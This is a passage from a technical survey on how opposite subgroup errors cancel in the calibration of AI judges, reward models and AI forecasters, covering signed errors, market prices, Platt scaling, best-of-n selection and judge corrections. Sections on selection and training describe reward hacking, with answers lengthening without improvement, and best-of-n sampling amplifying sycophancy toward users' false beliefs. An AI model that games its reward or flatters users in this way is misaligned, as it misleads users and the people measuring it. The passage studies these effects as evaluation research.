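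Accuracy can also hide how many of a judge's verdicts changed. After the changes, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. So 15% of its verdicts changed, while its accuracy fell by about two points. Some of the wrong verdicts may have become correct because of a bias against the added feature, and others because of side effects of the rewriting or inconsistency.

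Most studies of judges and reward models report only accuracy, or an unsigned rate like these, for each category of cases, which loses the sign of the error. A judge with 80% accuracy on medical questions could be overrating medical answers or underrating them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, but this groups cases by outcome rather than by category. None of the studies in this section gives a reliability diagram for each subgroup, which would show whether opposite errors cancel within a confidence band.

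### Ratings that share one sign

Studies of rating scales report signed errors more often because they can subtract the human score from the judge's. In these studies, opposite errors are common but not universal.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI judges with three experts with psychiatric training. The judges and experts rated the same replies to people seeking mental health support, scoring seven attributes on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute, 26 had average scores that were too high. The two exceptions, both for informativeness, were at most 0.14 too low. Because nearly all the errors are in the same direction, they cancel very little, and the average bias makes the problem obvious.

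The errors still differ in size, and this matters once someone corrects the average. GPT-4o's scores were 0.52 points too high over the seven attributes. If we subtract 0.52 from all of them, the remaining errors have both signs:

| Attribute | GPT-4o's error | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.82 too high | 0.29 too high |
| Guidance | 0.77 too high | 0.25 too high |
| Helpfulness | 0.67 too high | 0.14 too high |
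| Informativeness | 0.46 too high | 0.06 too low |
| Relevance | 0.39 too high | 0.14 too low |
| Understanding | 0.35 too high | 0.18 too low |
| Safety | 0.22 too high | 0.31 too low |

Recalibrating a judge so that its average error is zero leaves opposite subgroup errors whenever the subgroup errors are unequal, because errors that average zero can't all have the same sign. The judge may therefore have erred in only one direction before recalibration.

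In the study by Kucia and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B made opposite errors on one of two sets of essays by English learners. It graded each trait separately, using a prompt that named the traits but didn't define them. On the ELLIPSE essays, its scores were too low for all six traits, by amounts ranging from 0.12 points for cohesion to 1.05 for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. On the DREsS essays, its scores were 0.18 too high for content, 0.24 too low for organization and 0.50 too low for language. The average over those three traits is 0.19 too low, which hides the overrating of content and understates the harshness on language. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also cites earlier work in which AI graders gave essays lower scores than humans did.

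AI judges often use less of the scale than humans do. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studied this tendency in clinical scoring, where errors at the extremes of the scale most affect screening decisions. When work is sorted by its human score, even a perfectly calibrated judge would seem to overrate weak work and underrate strong work, because the human score is the outcome being predicted. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show that AI judges are biased in these ways.

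Sorting by the judge's score can give the opposite result. On the school essays, Llama-3.1-70B's scores were less spread out than the human scores, and the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between them. So when the model scores an essay one point above its average, the human score is only about two thirds of a point above its own average. The model's high scores are too high and its low scores too low, even though it uses less of the scale.

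### Reward models by dialect and style

The best evidence that reward models' errors can change direction by topic comes from a study of dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, pairing both versions with the same correct answer. On algorithm problems, the standard version scored 0.43 points higher on average. On logic and planning problems, it scored 0.08 and 0.14 points lower, respectively, and on maths there was no clear difference. The unweighted average gap across the four tasks is only 0.06 points in favour of the standard version.

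These effects are all small compared with the spread of the scores, and pooling ten models with different reward scales makes their exact sizes hard to interpret. They may also matter less than they seem to, because the dialect was in the problem, and a shift that applies equally to every answer doesn't change the probability that one answer beats another. Such a shift would matter to a developer who compares rewards across problems, for instance by keeping every response above a fixed score.

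*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally prefer answers in White Mainstream English to answers in African American Language, whether the prompt is in White Mainstream English or African American Language. This finding comes from comparing rewards, so it shows that an answer's dialect affects its reward, but not how far the models' preference departs from what users want.

*PRIMEAPE* tested AI judges and found that both language gaps were close to zero when it excluded the three judges that most often failed to give valid verdicts.

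Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the style preferences of reward models, AI judges and humans in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon, and had people compare 100 pairs for each feature. The AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while humans chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than humans did, so the two kinds of evaluator erred in opposite directions. The reward models chose vague and jargon-filled answers much more often than humans did.

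The study's headline figure, a 39.4% rate of disagreement with humans, does not include the direction of the disagreements. For flattery, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, even though they chose the flattering answer almost as often as humans did overall. The disagreements must therefore have run in both directions in nearly equal numbers. The reward models may overrate flattery on some questions and underrate it on others. But only three people judged each pair, and when opinion is evenly split their majority is nearly random, so chance alone could produce much of the disagreement.

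## Opposite errors in AI forecasts

An AI forecaster's calibration figure combines forecasts that differ in subject (elections and football matches, for example), time horizon and degree of certainty, so errors on one kind of question can cancel opposite errors on another.

The mix of topics is often uneven. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 76% of the events were about sport, 8% about entertainment and 7% about politics, reflecting what the prediction market Kalshi offered. If a model's political forecasts were all off by 10 percentage points, they would add at most 0.007 to its expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers checked that their results held when they reweighted the events towards a more even mix, but a reweighted figure is still an average across topics, so opposite errors can still cancel out.

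### Results by topic

Most published breakdowns by topic use the Brier score, which has no sign. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gave six models nothing but the text of each Polymarket question and scored them separately on about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025. These are the scores for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, leaving out two topics with only 14 questions each:

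| Topic | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| All topics | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.192 |

The newer version is only 0.009 worse overall, but 0.127 worse on geopolitics. The 34 geopolitical questions make up about 2% of the set but account for roughly a third of the overall gap. Both versions answered the same 34, so the difference can't come from how evenly the outcomes split. But the scores aren't enough to tell whether Opus 4.6 gave geopolitical events probabilities that were too high or too low, and a few surprising outcomes could change an average over 34 questions a lot.

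Papers report ECE by topic less often, and it also doesn't show the direction of the error. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions, 25 in each of six topics. GPT-5's ECE ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sport. Adding news articles to the prompt lowered its ECE from 0.17 to 0.12 on politics but raised it from 0.09 to 0.16 on geopolitics. With 25 questions per topic, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

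The scoring also seems to be faulty. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40. A model that is at least 50% sure of each answer can't score worse than 0.34 at that accuracy. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a confidence, and the most likely explanation is that the scoring treated high confidence in "no" as a high probability of "yes". The same error may affect the other models' figures.

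*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) is the study with the most information about the direction of errors. Lu gave twelve models news summaries and 464 questions from Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and build a track record. Its results by topic are also Brier scores. On the main set of 334 questions, eleven of the twelve models did better on politics than on economics. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.120 on politics, 0.135 on economics and 0.189 on environment and energy.

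Lu's calibration curves show the direction of the errors, but they pool all the topics. Most models over-predicted the events they rated likely. Qwen3-32B, for instance, gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened half the time. Lu then asked the same models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the result. With this prompt, two Claude models erred in the other direction, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The direction of a model's error can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the questions.

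These studies show that performance varies by topic, but they don't show that opposite errors cancel, because none of them reports a signed error for each topic.

### Difficulty

A test called LifeEval gives better evidence on how the sign of the calibration error changes with difficulty. Michael and colleagues, whose eleven models were too sure of their answers on average, built it with difficulty levels set in advance. They tell a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability, so individual outcomes add no noise.

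For the hardest version (within one year), the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the easiest (within 20 years), the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The average residual, true probability minus confidence, was −24.6 points on the hard questions and +11.5 points on the easy ones. A test with equal numbers of each would show overconfidence of about 6.6 points. A test with 68% easy questions and 32% hard ones would show almost no average bias, even though the average error on each group would be unchanged.

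Over the whole of LifeEval, o3's average confidence of 54.1% nearly matched its average true probability of success, 54.2%. But its confidence changed too little with difficulty. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to its errors, which implies about 15 percentage points more overconfidence on a question where the best possible guess has a 20% chance of success than on one where the best guess is certain to succeed. The effect was far stronger in Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

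The usual explanation, from research on people, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence. The study's other tests showed the same pattern. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, and they tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles. LifeEval is the stronger evidence because its difficulty levels don't depend on which answers were wrong.

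The effect may not carry over from guessing lifespans with a life table to forecasting elections, where nobody knows the true probability of a single result. If it does, forecasts will be too extreme on questions with a probability near 50% and not extreme enough on questions that are nearly settled. A benchmark's calibration figure would then depend on how many of each it contains. Question difficulty does have a large influence on scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) attributes to it 62% of the variance in performance on ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark that combines prediction-market questions with questions generated from data series such as share prices.

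### Time horizon

Errors can also grow in one direction as forecasts reach further ahead. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of values instead of a single probability, including a high value that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. They scored the whole range by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold.

On simulated strategy games, more capable models did better at the shortest horizon and worse at the longest, with correlations between capability and performance of +0.67 and −0.42 respectively. The more capable models detected fast growth and extended it, so the high values in their forecasts were far too high when the growth stopped, while the low values hardly moved. The same reversal appeared in 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, but not in artificial series that grew in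 a straight line before a crash, where more capable models did better.

On yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored at a single ordinary threshold, the result was the opposite, and more capable models did better even at long horizons (+0.45). These models overestimate the probability that a fast-growing quantity will pass a very high level, and a benchmark with no questions about very high levels won't detect this error.

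### What a market price means

The best evidence on the direction of forecasting errors by topic comes from human prediction markets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The contracts pay one dollar if an event happens, so people commonly read a price of 75 cents as a 75% probability. The study didn't test AI forecasters, but they are often trained on these prices or compared with them.

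According to calibration curves fitted separately to each topic, Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 88.6% of the time in politics and 69.1% in weather. The price was therefore 13.6 points too low in politics and 5.9 points too high in weather. In a pool with 2.3 weather trades for every political one, these errors would cancel and 75 cents would look exactly right.

Le summarizes each topic with the same recalibration slope and intercept that Van Calster and colleagues use for medical models. A slope above 1 means that prices are too timid, and one below 1 that they are too extreme. The slope depends heavily on how long before resolution the trade took place:

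| Time to resolution | Politics | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.37 |

If the intercept is zero, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 83% with a slope of 1.83 and 64% with a slope of 0.69. Below 50 cents, each slope adjusts the price in the opposite direction, so a political contract at 30 cents, with the slope of 1.83, would have about a 17% chance. Political prices are therefore too low for favorites and too high for outsiders.

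Weather prices are too extreme in the last two days before resolution and not extreme enough earlier. Their overall expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.016, compared with 0.117 for politics, but that figure combines time horizons with opposite errors.

Between one and three hours before resolution, the overall slope for politics was 0.93, which looks close to calibrated but combines groups of contracts with very different slopes. Contracts on the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, and contracts on the Trump administration, which made up 63% of the trades, had a slope of 1.08. A small group of contracts on the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that contracts with higher prices paid out slightly less often. Le suspects that those markets were thinly traded and out of date.

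These slopes are less certain than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades can depend on one election result. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors became about 50 times larger. Roughly half of the variation in slopes across 216 combinations of topic, horizon and trade size was estimation noise. Political prices were still too close to 50%, and weather prices were still more extreme than average. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45, but Polymarket had too few weather contracts for a comparison. Le leaves open whether any of these patterns will last.

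### Training and grading on prices

Researchers use market prices at different stages of AI forecasting. Murphy includes the price in the prompt for market questions, as do the three rival systems in his comparison. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, train a small model to correct other models' forecasts, using outcomes and human forecasts. For Polymarket questions, the human forecasts are past prices. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compare forecasts with current prices when a market hasn't resolved. On 1,750 open markets, their system's mean squared difference from the price was 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without it. They take a smaller difference as a likely sign of better forecasts.

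That is reasonable evidence that search helps, because an uninformed forecast will usually be far from the price. It is weaker evidence about calibration. Suppose a political contract trades at 75 cents and the true probability is 88.6%. A forecaster that gives 88.6% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.0185 when graded against the price, while one that copies the price gets zero. If both were graded against outcomes over many such contracts, the first forecaster's average penalty would be lower by the same amount.

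If the patterns Le found persist, a model trained only to match Kalshi prices would learn to give probabilities too close to 50% on politics and too close to 0% or 100% on next-day weather. Dai and colleagues also train on outcomes, which works against these errors, and they exclude sport, weather and cryptocurrency from their data.

### One Platt scaling for every question

Many AI forecasting systems run a model several times, combine the results and then apply a single correction to the final probability. Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling with no intercept, which multiplies the log-odds by a fixed √3. This turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 20% into 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. They chose it because their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, perhaps 60% when 85% was justified.

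The correction takes little compute, and on 498 ForecastBench questions it reduced the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, or about 6%. Fitting the correction to a different set of questions, instead of using the fixed multiplier, gave a score of 0.1104, which kept a little over half of the gain.

Other systems need the opposite correction. Dai and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too extreme, and Lu found the same for likely events. The difficulty effect could explain part of this disagreement, since forecasts look too moderate on easy questions and too extreme on hard ones. But the studies also differ in their models, prompts and use of search, and none of them separates these causes.

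A correction based only on the score can't fix errors that differ between questions with the same score. Suppose an AI forecaster had the errors Le reports for Kalshi markets, so that events it gives a 75% chance happen 88.6% of the time in politics and 69.1% of the time in weather. The √3 multiplier would raise its 75% forecasts to 87%. The political forecasts would then be almost right, but the weather forecasts would be 18 points too high instead of 6. With equal numbers of each, the mean squared error against the true probabilities would rise from 0.011 to 0.016. With enough political questions in the test set, the same correction would lower the average error even though it made the weather forecasts worse.

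Dai and colleagues measured how well Platt scaling transfers between sites. They fitted it on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested it on later questions from those sites and on 3,208 from Kalshi:

| Qwen3-32B | ECE on Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Correction that also reads the question | 0.046 | 0.059 |

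Platt scaling improved calibration on the original sites but worsened it on Kalshi. The small model that Dai and colleagues trained (last row) improved calibration on both. It can treat two questions differently even when their original forecasts were the same. Dai and colleagues don't break these results down by topic, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from correcting opposite errors.

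Murphy tried an intermediate method, Platt scaling with a separate offset for each source of questions. An offset can correct forecasts for a source whose events the model generally over-predicts, but it can't make forecasts more extreme for one source and less extreme for another. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, without market prices in the prompt, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points to a 100-point accuracy index and the version with offsets added 1.80. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, Murphy found no clear overall gain from calibration.

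### Parity with top human forecasters

Alur and colleagues report that their system matches superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of questions built from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106.

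The AI system's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench depends on a final correction, Platt scaling. Without it, the average of the system's forecasts scored 0.1140, slightly behind the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues therefore tried the same kind of correction on the human forecasts, and their system stayed ahead even with the multiplier that suited the humans best. But the lead is small, since a single adjustment to every forecast changes the score by almost twice as much as the gap between the system and the superforecasters.

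People did much better than models in other comparisons, though not always on equal terms. In the test by Dai and colleagues, the human crowd scored 0.061 on 1,614 questions and the best corrected model scored 0.125 (lower is better). But the crowd could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models' training data ended before the test period.

Lu concludes that expert forecasters on Metaculus are far better than o3, but compares the experts' median Brier score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's mean, 0.1352. Most questions have an unsurprising answer, so the median doesn't reflect the few large misses that dominate a mean. The experts' mean was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's, but they answered only 157 of the 334 questions, so these scores don't settle who is better.

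The standings among AI systems also change quickly. Murphy compared his own system with Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, three leading systems on the ForecastBench leaderboard as of 20 April 2026. His system beat Cassi and Foresight-32B on 400 past questions and was statistically level with Grok 4.20, which had answered only half of them. He notes that the leaderboard has changed since.

The overall score in that comparison averages two very different scores. Murphy's system had a Brier score, converted from the 100-point index, of about 0.026 on market questions and 0.139 on questions from data series. It beat a simple baseline, made of market prices and historical frequencies, by 3.4 index points overall. The lead was 2.3 points on market questions, which could be chance, and 4.5 points on data series. The advantage was therefore clear only on data-series questions, such as whether a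 share price will rise, where the baseline uses only the historical frequency of such events.

Even this breakdown doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) points out that ForecastBench focuses mainly on accuracy rather than calibration, and none of these comparisons gives the average residual by topic for both the AI and the humans. Two forecasters with the same Brier score could make opposite mistakes, with one underconfident about elections and the other overconfident about the economy. Someone who needs election forecasts would have good reason to prefer one of them, but the overall scores wouldn't show which.

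## What happens when the mix of cases changes

If a system makes opposite errors on two kinds of case, its average bias is zero only if the two kinds occur in one particular proportion.

### The mix formula

For any set of subgroups that covers all the cases without overlap,

average bias = sum over subgroups of (share of cases × average residual).

In the running example, the judge gives every answer 0.70, and its average residual is −0.15 on long answers and +0.15 on short ones. With equal numbers of each, the average residual over all answers is 0.5 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0. If long answers rise to 90% of the total and the judge's errors on each type stay the same, the overall average becomes 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × 0.15 = −0.12. The judge still predicts that 70% of the answers are correct, but only 58% are.

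Each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of long answers moves the average bias by 0.03, a tenth of the difference between the two subgroup errors. The larger that difference, the more the test result depends on the mix of lengths. A second judge that overrated both kinds of answer by 0.05 would look worse in the original test, but its bias would stay at −0.05 for any mix. The average bias can never exceed the largest subgroup error in size, which here is 0.15.

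The same thing can happen to forecasts. At a price of 75 cents, the opposite errors that Le found in Kalshi's political and weather markets cancel when there are 2.3 weather trades for every political one. If an election raised the political share of such a pool to half of the trades, a 75-cent price would be almost 4 points too low on average.

These calculations assume that the error within each subgroup stays the same, but it may change. Half of the long answers in the running example are code, and only 35% of those are correct. If all the long answers were code, the residual on long answers would be −0.35 instead of −0.15, and someone who tracked only length couldn't predict the change.

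### Selection changes the mix by itself

The mix can also change because people use the scores to choose between cases. Suppose a model writes a long answer and a short answer to each question, and every answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The judge scores the long answers 0.85 and the short ones 0.55, so its errors cancel over each pair. But anyone who keeps the higher-scoring answer from each pair keeps only long answers, and the judge overstates their chance of being correct by 15 percentage points.

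Picking the long answer does no harm here except to inflate the score, because the two answers are equally good. If the short answer had an 80% chance of being correct and the scores stayed the same, the judge would still pick the long one, and accuracy would be ten points lower than if it had picked the short one.

Best-of-n sampling makes this kind of choice among more answers. A model writes n answers to a prompt, and a reward model or judge picks the one with the highest score. If each answer in the example is equally likely to be long or short, a short one wins only when all n are short:

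| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is long | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.075 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.131 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.149 |

A calibration test on randomly sampled answers corresponds to the first row, so it would find no bias at all.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove which traits best-of-n sampling makes more common. They focus on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof covers any trait. For a given answer, let U be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score no higher. Best-of-n sampling makes a trait more common if the average of U^(n−1) is higher among answers with the trait than among answers without it. When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. A trait can therefore become more common even if it lowers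 the average score, as long as it is common among the highest-scoring answers.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same effect for correct and wrong answers. A reward model may score correct answers higher on average, while its scores for wrong answers vary more. With a few samples, the higher average matters most and best-of-n sampling improves accuracy. With many samples, the top score is increasingly likely to belong to a badly overrated wrong answer. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

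n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by one point and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this happens at about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it happens at about 3,000.

To test this, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score answers to maths and coding problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and an answering model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones, and in some settings accuracy fell as n grew. Opposite subgroup errors are one possible cause of the extra variability. If a reward model overrates some kinds of wrong answer and underrates others, the errors can cancel in the average score for wrong answers but still widen the spread. The main analysis sorts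 answers only by correctness, so it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from subgroup errors.

### Selection on noise

The highest of several scores tends to overstate true accuracy, even when there are no subgroup errors. Suppose a developer tests four prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on separate sets of 16 questions. Their measured accuracies will differ by chance, and the highest will overstate the true accuracy by about 12 points on average. With 256 questions per prompt, the overstatement is about 3 points.

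*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher on a small set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

Larger test sets reduce this kind of error, and fresh questions reveal it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Neither remedy helps with a judge that overrates long answers, because it will overrate them on the new questions too. Detecting that error requires outcomes from another source, such as human verdicts or unit test results.

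### Training against a reward model

Training can push the mix further than selection, because the model learns to write the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates. The usual method maximizes the reward while penalizing changes from the original model. Shapira and colleagues analyze its ideal solution, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(β × reward)

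and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A larger β means stronger optimization.

Suppose a model writes long answers half the time, and the reward model gives them 0.5 extra points although they are no better. The share of long answers rises to 62% when the optimization strength β is 1, 88% when it is 4, and 99% when it is 10. The bonus for length stays the same, but it affects more of the answers. If the original model almost never wrote long answers, moderate optimization would have little effect. In their experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps of this kind were common and changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tried.

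Length is the best-known practical example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how answers grow longer over successive rounds of training without a matching improvement in accuracy or helpfulness. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained chat models with a reward that depended only on length, and reproduced most of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences. The paper also cites evidence that AI judges' bias toward longer answers carries over to leaderboards. When researchers controlled for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, its agreement with a leaderboard based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

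Reward models differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on school maths problems, comparing cases where the correct answer was concise with cases where it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, chose correctly 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise. Of these, AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest gap, with 81.2% for concise answers and 56.2% for verbose ones. Selecting answers with DeBERTa would therefore tend to make them longer, while selecting with AllenAI-Llama-8B would tend to make them shorter.

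### Judges that accept or reject

Many AI judges give a verdict instead of a probability, and evaluators report the share of answers that the judge accepts. This share depends on the judge's sensitivity, the fraction of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the fraction of wrong answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so if the true accuracy is θ, the expected share it accepts is

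0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6 × θ.

| True accuracy | Expected share accepted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 20 points too high |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points too high |
| 75% | 75% | none |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points too low |
| 100% | 90% | 10 points too low |

This is the mix formula again, with correct and wrong answers as the two groups. Sorting cases by outcome is a mistake when checking calibration, but here we do it only to calculate the total. At 75% accuracy, the judge rejects as many correct answers as it accepts wrong ones, so an evaluator who tested it only on a model with that accuracy would conclude that the judge's scores need no correction. The judge also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 40 points, from 50% to 90%, looks like 24 points.

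Real judges can be much more lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still be right about 91% of the time.

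Such a judge would accept the right share of comments if about 95% of them were valid. Human experts rated 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's comments as valid, and the judge would be expected to accept 95.0%. They rated 86.5% of GPT-4's comments as valid, but the judge would be expected to accept 93.2%. The judge would therefore show a gap of 1.9 points between the two models, when the true gap is 8.9.

If evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can reverse the calculation:

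true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, an accepted share of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%. This formula comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening by Rogan and Gladen. Estimating the two rates requires a set of human-labelled answers. A simpler correction adds the average error found in the labelled set. But if 75% of the answers in that set were correct, the average error would be zero, and a model with 50% accuracy would still score 60% after the correction.

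The smaller the denominator, the more the formula magnifies errors. It is 0.60 for this judge but only 0.21 for one that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones. For that second judge, a one-point chance error in the share of comments accepted becomes almost five points in the estimate. With a limited number of labels, evaluators may do better to average the human verdicts alone. The formulas in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* imply that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the human average, even with unlimited answers for the judge to grade. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

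### One correction for two models

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every model takes less work, but it assumes the judge is equally good at grading each model's answers. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though it held well enough on their data. Their method estimates the judges' error rates and the models' accuracies together, using human labels for a few models. Its largest error was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

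Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when the assumption fails. If two models share a correction, most of the formula cancels when we subtract one estimate from the other:

estimated gap = raw gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For any judge better than chance, the denominator is between 0 and 1, so the correction widens the gap without reversing it. If the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, the correction increases that model's lead.

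Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its raw scores put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Fiedler then applied a correction that was measured on Qwen's answers and divides by 0.382, which increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33.0 points.

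These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Maths, Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 |

The shared correction's 95% interval for biology with Mistral Large ran from −49.3 to −19.4 and excluded the true value. Separate corrections avoided this error, but their interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method that starts from each model's human labels and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true size.

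Evaluators could have predicted the failure in biology, because the labelled answers showed clearly that the judges were worse at grading Gemma. The maths result is harder to guard against, because the test for a difference in the judge's overall quality was inconclusive. The two models performed almost equally well, yet the 95% interval for the shared correction still excluded zero.

Fiedler also found a comparison that was right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated Gemma's accuracy at 72.3% and Qwen's at 69.8%, but the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled and the estimated gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6.

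When a judge's error rates depend on a known feature, such as answer length, evaluators can measure them separately for long and short answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests applying the correction within each group and then averaging the results, weighted by each group's share of the test set. This corrects for a change in the share of long answers, but not for any other difference in how well the judge grades the two models.

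### Estimating prevalence in a new population

Prevalence is the share of a population that belongs to some category, such as the share of posts that break a website's rules. One way to estimate it is to average the probabilities a language model gives to each item. If those probabilities are calibrated only on average, the estimate can be wrong when the population changes. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that multicalibration, meaning approximate calibration in every subgroup of a chosen collection, can prevent this.

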